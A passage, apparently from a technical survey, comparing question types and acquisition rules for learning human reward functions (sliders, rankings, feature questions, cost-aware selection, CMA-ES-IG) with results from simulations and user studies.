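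The paper turns this into a bound on the worst-case error, which is the error of the worst-performing weight vector, by alignment or by relative reward, among all those consistent with the answers. It proves that for the same questions and without noise, this error is never larger with a slider than with choices. Any weights that explain a slider answer also explain the corresponding choice, so the weights consistent with the slider answers are a subset of those consistent with the choices, and the worst member of a subset can't be worse than the worst member of the whole set.

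Both conditions matter. An acquisition rule adapts to the answers, so in real use the two types soon lead to different questions. With noise, the equation can also rule out the true reward. If a person means 0.3 but marks 0.4, the preference is still right, but the equation defines the wrong hyperplane, so the program has to treat each marked position as approximate.

In the four-trajectory example, A–C revealed very little as a choice, but it can reveal much more as a slider question. A's lead over C can be 1, 3, 5 or 7 points, and 7 is the largest possible difference. With α = 1, the slider positions are therefore 0.14, 0.43, 0.71 and 1, so one answer without noise reveals both coins. Noise makes the choice of pair matter again. Neighbouring positions correspond to opposite results of the first coin, so with noise of 0.1 the program mistakes A for B, or the reverse, about 12% of the time.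 A slider question about A and B causes this mistake less than 1% of the time.

### Changing the type and changing the rule

The same paper tests both kinds of change in one simulation, a version of Driver with ten features. The researchers drew 71 hidden weight vectors and paired each with four values of α, giving 284 runs per method. Every question used trajectories from a pool of 200, each the best under some reward function. The slider error had a standard deviation of 0.1.

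After 20 questions, sliders had raised alignment from 0.77 to 0.86 with information gain, from 0.67 to 0.76 with maximum regret, and from 0.64 to 0.75 with random questions. An appendix gives somewhat different figures for the same experiment, so the table shows the improvements from both:

| Change | Alignment, main text | Alignment, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Soft choice to slider, with information gain | +0.09 | +0.11 |
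| Soft choice to slider, with maximum regret | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Soft choice to slider, with random questions | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| Random to maximum regret, with soft choices | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Random to maximum regret, with sliders | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Random to information gain, with soft choices | +0.13 | +0.16 |
| Random to information gain, with sliders | +0.11 | +0.13 |

Sliders therefore improved alignment far more than replacing random questions with maximum regret did, but no more than replacing them with information gain did. Sliders improved each rule by a similar amount, so the gains from sliders and from a better rule largely add up. With sliders, the differences between maximum regret and random questions are small enough to be due to chance.

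The main text reports that changing the type of question raised relative reward from 0.97 to 1 with either active rule and from 0.94 to 0.97 with random questions. Switching from random questions to an active rule also raised it by about 0.03. Neither gain could have been much larger, because the car already drove almost as well as it could.

Results from earlier in the sessions are more informative. According to the appendix, after ten questions, random slider questions reached the same alignment as soft choices selected by information gain (0.67) and a slightly higher relative reward (0.96 against 0.95). With information gain, ten slider questions gave better alignment than 20 soft choices (0.81 against 0.79). But after five questions, the rule mattered for behaviour too. Maximum regret had the highest relative reward, 0.96 with sliders and 0.91 with soft choices, compared with 0.92 and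 0.89 for information gain.

The set-up may overstate the slider's advantage over soft choices. To keep the noise model the same, the researchers simulated a soft choice as a slider with three positions, −1, 0 and 1, so the person says "about equal" whenever the slider would have been nearer the middle than an end. In the four-trajectory example with α = 1, the person gives that answer 98% of the time for A and B, although they differ by 2 points. Under the usual soft-choice model, with δ = 1, the figure would be 22%. The effect is smaller for people with a low α, who move the slider to the ends sooner. The researchers also report that strict choices did slightly worse than their soft ones, and that in the original Driver the weights were learned better from their soft choices than from those in earlier work. The soft-choice baseline therefore doesn't seem to have been weak overall, though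 it may have been weak for close pairs.

The size of the slider's advantage depended on the task. In the original Driver, with four features, every method learned quickly and the gap was smaller. With an error of 0.3 instead of 0.1, all methods did worse, but sliders still led on alignment and relative reward. The difference at that noise level almost vanished on a third measure, which was how well the program predicted held-out answers. The researchers attribute this to the measure, which hardly penalises bad predictions when the assumed noise is high.

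### Sliders with real people

Two user studies with a Fetch robot that serves drinks found a different balance. The robot could bring milk, juice or water, turn a pan in its way, pass over or behind it, and vary its height and speed. The pool held 120 trajectories. Each participant answered ten questions per method, watched the best trajectory under each learned reward function, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences. They also answered ten random slider questions to test the program's predictions. The score is the logarithm of the probability the program gave to those answers, so closer to zero is better.

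| Study | Type and rule | Prediction score | Rating of the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 18 people | Soft choice, random | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| First, 18 people | Slider, random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| First, 18 people | Slider, information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| Second, 14 people | Soft choice, information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |
| Second, 14 people | Slider, information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |

For prediction, the type of question mattered more than the rule for choosing questions. Changing from soft choices to sliders improved the score by 15 points with random questions and by 17 with information gain. Changing from random questions to information gain improved it by 6.5 points. All three differences were highly significant.

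Training on slider answers might make slider answers easier to predict. To check this, the researchers repeated part of the analysis, training on only seven questions and testing on three slider answers and three soft choices. Sliders still performed significantly better, but choosing slider questions by information gain no longer significantly beat choosing them at random (p = 0.098).

The predictions were not very good in absolute terms. If the scores use natural logarithms, a program that considered all 21 slider positions equally likely would score about −30.4. Only the combination of sliders and information gain beat that, and only slightly. The researchers had estimated the noise at 0.35 from a pilot with three people, and they take this high value as a sign that their model of how people use a slider may be inaccurate.

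Sliders did not clearly improve the ratings. With sliders, the average rating was slightly lower for random questions and slightly higher for questions chosen by information gain, but neither difference was significant. Information gain raised the rating by 0.6, which was borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05), so the rule for choosing questions may have mattered more to the robot's final behaviour than the type of question. The researchers suspect that the task was too simple. Ten questions of either type were often enough to find a trajectory that people liked, while the slider's extra information helped to rank the rest. Participants found soft choices easier to answer and no less expressive.

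A program may be able to learn how strongly a person prefers something without asking. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers the strength from data already recorded with ordinary comparisons, so the question stays simple and existing datasets remain usable, although any such signal adds its own noise.

### Ranking all four trajectories

A ranking reveals several preferences at once. The usual way to model it is the Plackett-Luce model, in which the person picks the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the chance of picking an option is proportional to e raised to its reward. The probability of the order A, B, C, D is therefore

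e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D)) × e^r(C) / (e^r(C) + e^r(D))

With two options, this model is the logistic model used for comparisons. With more, the probability that A ranks above B is still the logistic function of their difference in reward, regardless of the other options. Once the rewards are fixed, the order of A and B is independent of the order of C and D. One ranking of the four trajectories therefore contains the answers to both A–B and C–D, so it must yield at least their combined 1.34 bits.

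The full calculation gives 1.37 bits. The small surplus comes from how the two pairs interleave. If C beats B, for example, B is probably the worse of A and B. The next table also includes a question that shows all four trajectories but asks only for the best one:

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected regret, all four available | Expected regret, only C and D available |
|---|---|---|---|
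| A–B | 0.47 | 0.24 | 2.00 |
| C–D | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Best of four | 0.49 | 0.27 | 1.92 |
| Ranking of four | 1.37 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Information gain had chosen C–D, and maximum regret had chosen A–B. If the person ranks all four options instead, we don't have to choose between the two rules, because the ranking identifies the better of A and B, and the better of C and D, as reliably as direct comparisons would.

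Showing more options doesn't by itself make a question more useful. The maximum information from asking for the best of four is twice that from a strict choice between two, but here the question yields barely more information than comparing A with B and leaves slightly more regret. The person nearly always names A or B, and in the rare cases when they name C or D, the program learns nothing about which of A and B to recommend.

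The ranking yields less than a third of its 4.58-bit ceiling. There were only two coins to learn about, so there were only 2 bits of uncertainty. The ranking also removes the need for a selection rule only because it covers the whole pool. With 30 candidates there are 27,405 ways to choose four, and the program needs a rule again. A rule that favours good behaviour and a rule that favours information could then select quite different groups.

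### Pairs, rankings and limits in one test

In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) compared pairwise comparisons, partial rankings and full rankings, using information gain to choose the questions for all three. They also tested their own question type, in which a person sets a target and a strict limit for each goal, looks at a few options, and then moves one target or limit instead of comparing the options.

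Their main application is brachytherapy, a cancer treatment that places a radiation source inside the body. A plan has to give the tumour a high dose and spare the organs around it. A clinician might aim to cover 95% of the tumour but refuse anything below 90%. When the clinician changes one of these numbers, the program treats the change as a ranking of the plans on screen, with those closest to the new value ranked as most relevant. It then uses the Plackett-Luce model to update its estimate of the clinician's priorities.

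A medical expert used all four methods on three past cases, each with six goals, and had 30 minutes to find a plan. Chen and colleagues divided each result by that of the plan approved in the clinic, so 1 means equally good. Pairs and partial rankings both scored 0.80, full rankings 0.82, and targets and limits 1.11. In one case, the approved plan covered 95.6% of the tumour and gave the bladder a dose of 457.8 centigrays. With targets and limits, the expert found a plan that covered more of the tumour (96.0%) and gave the bladder a lower dose (436.2 centigrays). With pairs, the expert struggled to improve on 89.0% coverage and a bladder dose of 556.3 centigrays.

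A ranking can convey much more information than a pairwise comparison, yet rankings made almost no difference here. This may be because none of the three question types let the expert say directly what was wrong with the proposed plans. A limit does, in units clinicians already use, and it shows the program where to look for the next plan.

The new method differed in how it chose its options as well as in the type of question it asked. It used an upper-confidence bound to find good plans and then a second step to pick a small, varied set. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues gave every type the same selection method on a standard test problem. Pairs and rankings did better than they had under information gain, so the rule mattered, but targets and limits still did better than both. The answers came from simulated people who followed fixed rules for moving the limits towards an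 ideal solution, which may have made that type look better than it is.

A study with 21 online workers supports part of the result. The workers chose a magazine cover from computer-generated images that traded realism against vivid colour. By the second round, the new method had found better images than pairs or full rankings, and both differences just reached significance (p = 0.05). Its lead over partial rankings was not significant (p = 0.07). The version in this study also highlighted promising images just outside the person's limits, so the type of answer was again not the only difference between the methods.

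### Asking which feature mattered

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan keep the comparison but also ask which feature was most responsible for the preference. A passenger might prefer the drive shown on the left because it keeps further from the other car. From the preference alone, the program can't determine whether distance, speed or lane position mattered most.

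They model the chance of naming feature f as proportional to

exp(β × w_f × |φ_f(P) − φ_f(Q)|)

so the person tends to name a feature that is important to them and differs a lot between the two drives. A high β means that people identify the right feature reliably. With β = 0, they name one at random and the second question adds nothing.

Volume removal selected the questions of both types from the same pool. In simulations with 20 true reward functions and up to 40 questions, the feature question improved all four measures, including alignment and regret in new road situations. It did so whether or not the simulated people made errors.

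In a small pilot with real people, participants also compared drives more consistently when the comparisons came with a feature question. The researchers estimated consistency on a scale where a higher number means fewer errors. The estimate was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. For two drives that differ by 1 point, a person would choose the better one 83% of the time at 1.6 and more than 99% of the time at 5.65. One reason may be that the program selected drives that differed in only a few features, which makes them easier to compare. Most participants also felt that thinking about features helped them to compare.

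The researchers simulated imperfect people using separate noise levels for the two question types, so the results combine the effect of the information in the second answer with the effect of the change in how people make the comparison. The test with perfect people isolates the effect of the information, because there were no errors to reduce, and the feature question still helped.

Letting people skip the feature question improved learning. In a test with one true reward function, the probability the program assigned to weights close to the truth rose from 0.6 to at least 0.8. But when the researchers had the program account for possible skips in choosing its questions, that probability fell to 0.23, about as bad as having no feature question. They suspect that volume removal works badly with this model of the person. A richer question type can therefore lose its benefit if the rule for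 choosing questions doesn't work well with it.

Ten people then answered 20 questions of each type and compared the resulting drives in ten new situations. They chose the drive learned with feature questions 74% of the time and rated it significantly higher for matching what they wanted and for balancing safety with efficiency. This is stronger evidence about behaviour than the slider studies provide. However, each feature question required a second answer. Feature questions also require features that people can understand, which a neural network's features usually aren't.

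A program can learn more from an ordinary comparison if it explains what it is unsure about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that has learned from demonstrations in which the person paid attention to some features and neglected others. The robot tells the person which feature they neglected and asks them to focus on it.

They also change the program's starting belief. Normally the program would treat everything in the demonstrations as evidence, including accidental behaviour on features the person ignored. Their "informed prior" keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, discards what they showed about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Information gain then selects questions about the neglected features without any change to the rule, because those are the features the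 program is uncertain about.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, the informed prior improved the reward of the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the ordinary prior. Learning was also faster with the informed prior than with a method that kept the ordinary prior but chose questions only for information about the neglected features, so changing the rule did not fully make up for a misleading prior.

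Twelve people then tried each of the two starting beliefs with and without the explanation. After ten comparisons, the informed prior and the explanation had each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The type of answer and the acquisition rule were the same throughout. But Merker and colleagues gave participants the task's goals and gave the program the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to infer.

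The simulations also show that an explanation can narrow the questions too much. When only one feature had been neglected, the explanation improved the results at first, but they then declined. If people look only at the distance to a bystander, their answers give no information about how to weigh that distance against keeping the mug upright. One participant also complained of being unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

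### Letting the program choose the type

A program can also use an acquisition rule to choose the type of question. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes each type as a choice from a different set of options. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. With a model of how people answer each type, the program can compute the information gain for each one and choose the type with the highest gain.

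In the four-trajectory example, maximizing information gain would select the ranking, at 1.37 bits, over the C–D comparison, at 0.87 bits. Under the Plackett-Luce model, it would never select a comparison of two trajectories over a ranking that includes both, because the ranking already contains the answer to the comparison. The calculation does not account for how long each question takes to answer.

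## What a question costs the person who answers

People take longer to rank four options than to choose between two, and a longer answer gives them more chances to make a mistake. Information gain doesn't account for the extra time, and it accounts for the mistakes only if the answer model predicts them.

### Bits per second

One remedy is to divide the information gain of each question by its expected cost:

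information rate = information gain / expected cost

Dividing a question's information gain by the time it takes to answer gives a rate in bits per second. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this rate to choose both the type of question and the number of items in it.

Their program has to learn to tell words with positive connotations, such as "healthy", from words with negative ones, such as "scary". It represents each word by 300 numbers and classifies it by the sign of a weighted sum of them, so the task is to learn the weights, as with a linear reward. The person can label one word, select the most positive or most negative word in a set and label it, or rank the whole set and mark where the positive words end.

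To estimate the cost, the researchers timed online participants on selection and ranking questions with two to eight words. A straight line fitted the times better than the curves they tried. For n words, the formulas are

selection time = 4.01 + 0.63n seconds

ranking time = −0.32 + 4.41n seconds

An extra word therefore adds, on average, seven times as much time to a ranking as to a selection. Individual times varied widely, and the number of words explained only 37% of the variation in ranking times and 11% in selection times.

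For selection questions, the information rate peaked at three words. For rankings, it kept rising up to ten words, the largest set considered. The likely reason is that each extra word adds the same amount of time to a selection but adds less and less to the most it could reveal. The most a ranking could reveal grows faster than the number of words, from 6.9 bits with four words to 25 bits with ten, while the estimated time rises only from 17 to 44 seconds.

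The time for ten words is extrapolated, since nobody in the study ranked more than eight. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also changed the response times to represent a different interface, and the best question became choosing one of two words. So the best number of words to include in a question depends on the interface as well as the task.

They report that choosing questions by information rate cut learning time by more than 57%, compared with asking only for labels of well-chosen words. The answers in this test came from simulated people, based on real people's ratings of the words. With sets of four words, multiplying the number of questions needed for 75% accuracy by the time per question gives these totals:

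| Type of question | Seconds each | Questions, words chosen by information gain | Total time | Questions, random words | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 min | over 2,000 | over 145 min |
| Select from four and label | 6.5 | 468 | 51 min | about 700 | 76 min |
| Rank four and label | 17.3 | 191 | 55 min | 315 | 91 min |

Rankings needed less than half as many questions as selections, but slightly more time. Ranking random words took about as long as labelling well-chosen ones, but needed only a quarter as many questions. Counting only questions would greatly overstate the benefit of rankings here.

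Rankings may also be less reliable. The researchers mixed in questions with an obvious answer and excluded people who got any of them wrong. Of 101 participants, 83 remained in the selection data but only 63 in the ranking data. The ranking checks were somewhat harder, with six possible answers instead of four, so the larger number of exclusions doesn't prove that people rank carelessly. Still, real people might make extra mistakes in long rankings, which the simulated people did not.

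### From words to trajectories

People take longer to watch a trajectory than to read a word. The next table applies the time formulas to the four-trajectory example, first as if both took the same time, and then with nine seconds added for watching each trajectory. The figures are rough because the original times include labelling the words.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Bits per minute, no watching time | Bits per minute, nine seconds each |
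|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.47 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| C–D | 0.87 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Best of four | 0.49 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Ranking of four | 1.37 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

The ranking gives the most information, but C–D gives the most per second in both cases. With watching time included, the ranking yields 1.37 bits in 53 seconds. Asking A–B and C–D separately takes one more question but yields nearly as much, 1.34 bits, in 47 seconds.

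Trying an option can take much longer than judging it. Park and Collins estimate two minutes for each new exoskeleton setting, and at that rate the number of new settings matters far more than the type of question.

Dividing by the time a question takes to answer doesn't make the question more relevant to the choice of trajectory. If the program instead divided the expected fall in regret by that time, it would ask the person to compare A and B.

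A question's cost can also determine when the program stops. Bıyık describes a method that ends the session when another question is no longer worth its cost. Suppose each question in the example costs 0.25 bits. The program asks C–D and A–B, then stops because repeating A–B would yield only 0.21 bits. This cost is hard to set because people don't normally measure their time in bits.

### Choosing the format along with the question

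The effort of answering varies even more when a person can answer in very different ways. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a robot that knows its task but not the side effects of its actions, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. The person can approve or reject actions, correct the robot as it moves, pick the safer of two actions, or demonstrate a safe one. They can also say how serious a side effect is, and in one task the program uses the direction of their gaze.

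The method chooses both the situations to ask about and the format of the question:

1. Group similar situations into clusters, for example all those with a vase on a carpet.
2. Sample situations from every cluster, taking more from those where the last answers contradicted the program's predictions.
3. Choose the format with the highest score and ask about all the sampled situations in that format.
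4. If the person answers, retrain a model that predicts whether each action has no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.
5. Update the scores and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The score of a format f in round t is

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V_f × C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, C(f) is the format's cost, n_f is the number of answers the program has received in that format, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. V_f measures how much the model's predictions still differ from the person's answers after it has trained on them.

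Anand and Saisubramanian's definition implies that V_f measures the remaining mismatch. If so, a low value is good, and V_f belongs in the denominator. The formula then favours formats that the model has learned from successfully, that have a low cost and that the person is likely to answer. However, the paper calls V_f the information gain and says that it is maximised, which is odd for a term in the denominator.

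The last term works like an upper-confidence bound, raising the score of formats the program has rarely used. Suppose that in round 10, corrections have a cost of 3, an answer probability of 0.6 and a mismatch of 0.1, which makes their first term 2.0. Approvals have a cost of 1, an answer probability of 0.9 and a mismatch of 0.5, which makes theirs 1.8. If the program has received corrections eight times and approvals once, the full scores are 2.5 for corrections and 3.3 for approvals, so it asks for approvals.

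The researchers tested the method in four simulations: a robot crossing a city, a robot avoiding vases, a robot pushing a box and the Atari game Freeway. The alternatives included always using the least burdensome format, always using the one the person was most likely to answer, and an earlier method that chooses formats by information gain, based on how reliably the person answers in each. The new method caused about as much harm as the best alternative, or less.

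Combining formats usually helped, but the best order depended on the task. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box task and after them in the vase task. This supports choosing the format during learning instead of fixing the order in advance.

Avoiding side effects made the robot slower. In the vase task, its average cost to reach the goal was 63.0, compared with 36.0 for a robot that ignored side effects. A robot that knew every penalty in advance averaged 54.5, so the learned model seems to have caused some unnecessary detours.

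The simulations leave out part of the burden on the person answering. The program was given the burden of each format and the chance of an answer beforehand, and any answer it received was accurate. In practice, a tired person may still answer, but badly, and the score has no term for that.

### Questions that show no progress

When a program chooses its questions by information gain, the robot movements it shows may not improve, even though the person ranking them will expect them to. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric explanation. The program learns most from options that are equally good under its current estimate of the weights but have very different features. If the features fill a ball centred on zero, these options lie at right angles to the estimated weights, so their estimated reward is zero, halfway between the best and the worst.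 As the estimate becomes more accurate, their true reward approaches zero too, so the program keeps showing mediocre movements even after it has learned what the person wants.

The four-trajectory example has a similar pattern, since information gain selects C–D, the pair with the lowest average reward.

CMA-ES, the search method that draws new candidates around the highest-ranked ones, has the opposite problem. Its options improve, but they are often too similar for people to rank reliably. The hybrid, CMA-ES-IG, tries to show options that are both good and easy to tell apart:

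1. Draw a large number of candidates from a normal distribution over trajectory features.
2. Sort them into as many clusters as there are options to show, and take the centre of each cluster.
3. Ask the person to rank these options.
4. Move the distribution towards the options they ranked highest, and widen it in directions that have led to improvement.
5. Use the same ranking to update the posterior over the reward weights, then return to step 1.

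The "IG" in CMA-ES-IG stands for information gain, but this version never calculates it. It relies on the distance between the clusters to make the ranking informative, and uses the posterior only to estimate the reward, not to choose the next question. This saves a lot of computation. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG took about 5 milliseconds to choose a question, while information gain took more than 6 seconds, a delay long enough for a person to notice.

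In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, 100 simulated people each ranked four options 30 times. The test task came from Fitzgerald and colleagues' *INQUIRE* (2022). This table shows the results averaged over the whole session, where quality is the true reward of the options shown:

| Method | Alignment, 8 features | 16 features | 32 features | Quality, 8 features | 16 features | 32 features |
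|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CMA-ES | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

With information gain, the quality of the options was zero throughout, as expected from the geometry. CMA-ES-IG offered better options but learned slightly more slowly in small problems. When Dennler and colleagues also ran the test with four features, its alignment was 0.88, compared with 0.93 for information gain. With 16 or 32 features, CMA-ES-IG both offered better options and learned the weights better.

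Dennler and colleagues then tried four simulated design tasks with four features each: landing a spacecraft, driving, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice. CMA-ES-IG again showed better options, and information gain again had the highest alignment. In the results for the voice task, CMA-ES-IG's alignment was 0.80 against 0.85 for information gain, although they report that it was never worse by more than 0.03, a margin they considered too small to notice.

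Both papers report the same study with 14 people, aged 19 to 32. Participants taught a robot arm how to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small social robot gestures for happiness, sadness and anger. They ranked three options at a time, a number the researchers chose to avoid overloading people's memory. Participants could also save a favourite for reference, which people in a pilot study had asked for. They then rated how much the robot adapted to them and how easy it was to teach, and ranked the three methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best):

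| Method | Adaptation (0–8) | Ease of use (0–8) | Average rank (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |

CMA-ES-IG scored significantly higher than both CMA-ES and information gain for adaptation and overall rank. It was significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain, which fits the fact that information gain tends to select questions people can answer reliably.

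The tasks had four and six features, and with that many features information gain usually learned the weights at least as well in simulation. People nevertheless ranked it last, so they seem to care about visible progress as well as accuracy. But the participants were university students, and they weren't asked to rate the final behaviour. The study shows that people preferred teaching with CMA-ES-IG, but it doesn't show that they ended up with a better robot.

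### Telling people what to look at

The explanations that Merker and colleagues add to comparisons, which ask people to focus on a neglected feature, can make a question easier without changing the options. Their answer model includes the effect on the person's attention. If s is the logistic function and a_f is the attention that the person pays to feature f, then

P(A preferred to B) = s( Σ a_f × w_f × (φ_f(A) − φ_f(B)) )

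Without an explanation, the program sets the attention value a_f to be equal for every feature. With one, it sets a_f to zero for every feature the explanation doesn't name. Comparing two trajectories that differ only in unnamed features then has an information gain of zero, so the program won't select that comparison.

In the four-trajectory example, A and B differ only in the second feature, and C and D only in the third. If the program tells the person to look only at the second feature, the information gain of C–D falls to zero and that of A–B stays the same, so the program selects A–B. But the program has to choose which feature to name beforehand. Merker and colleagues base this choice on a diagnosis of the person's earlier demonstrations. When the diagnosis wrongly listed a well-taught feature as neglected, the program discarded useful evidence and started from a worse estimate.

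When the program kept its ordinary starting belief, explanations eventually made learning worse with simulated people, but they improved the learned reward in the user study. The simulated people could already weigh all the features at once, so telling them to ignore some only removed information from their answers. Real people have limited attention and may answer better when they have less to consider.

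The 12 participants also found questions with explanations significantly easier to answer, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. The improved starting belief had no effect on workload. When participants ranked the four versions of the system, they showed no significant preference for explanations. One said that they liked balancing the features themselves. If someone does this after the program has told them to focus on one feature, their answer doesn't fit the answer model, because the program will attribute the whole choice to that feature.

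Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of 12 other people, who had corrected a robot by guiding its arm by hand. On a standard questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for guiding, which was not a significant difference. Without physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Comparisons clearly took less physical effort, but there was no good evidence that they were less tiring mentally.
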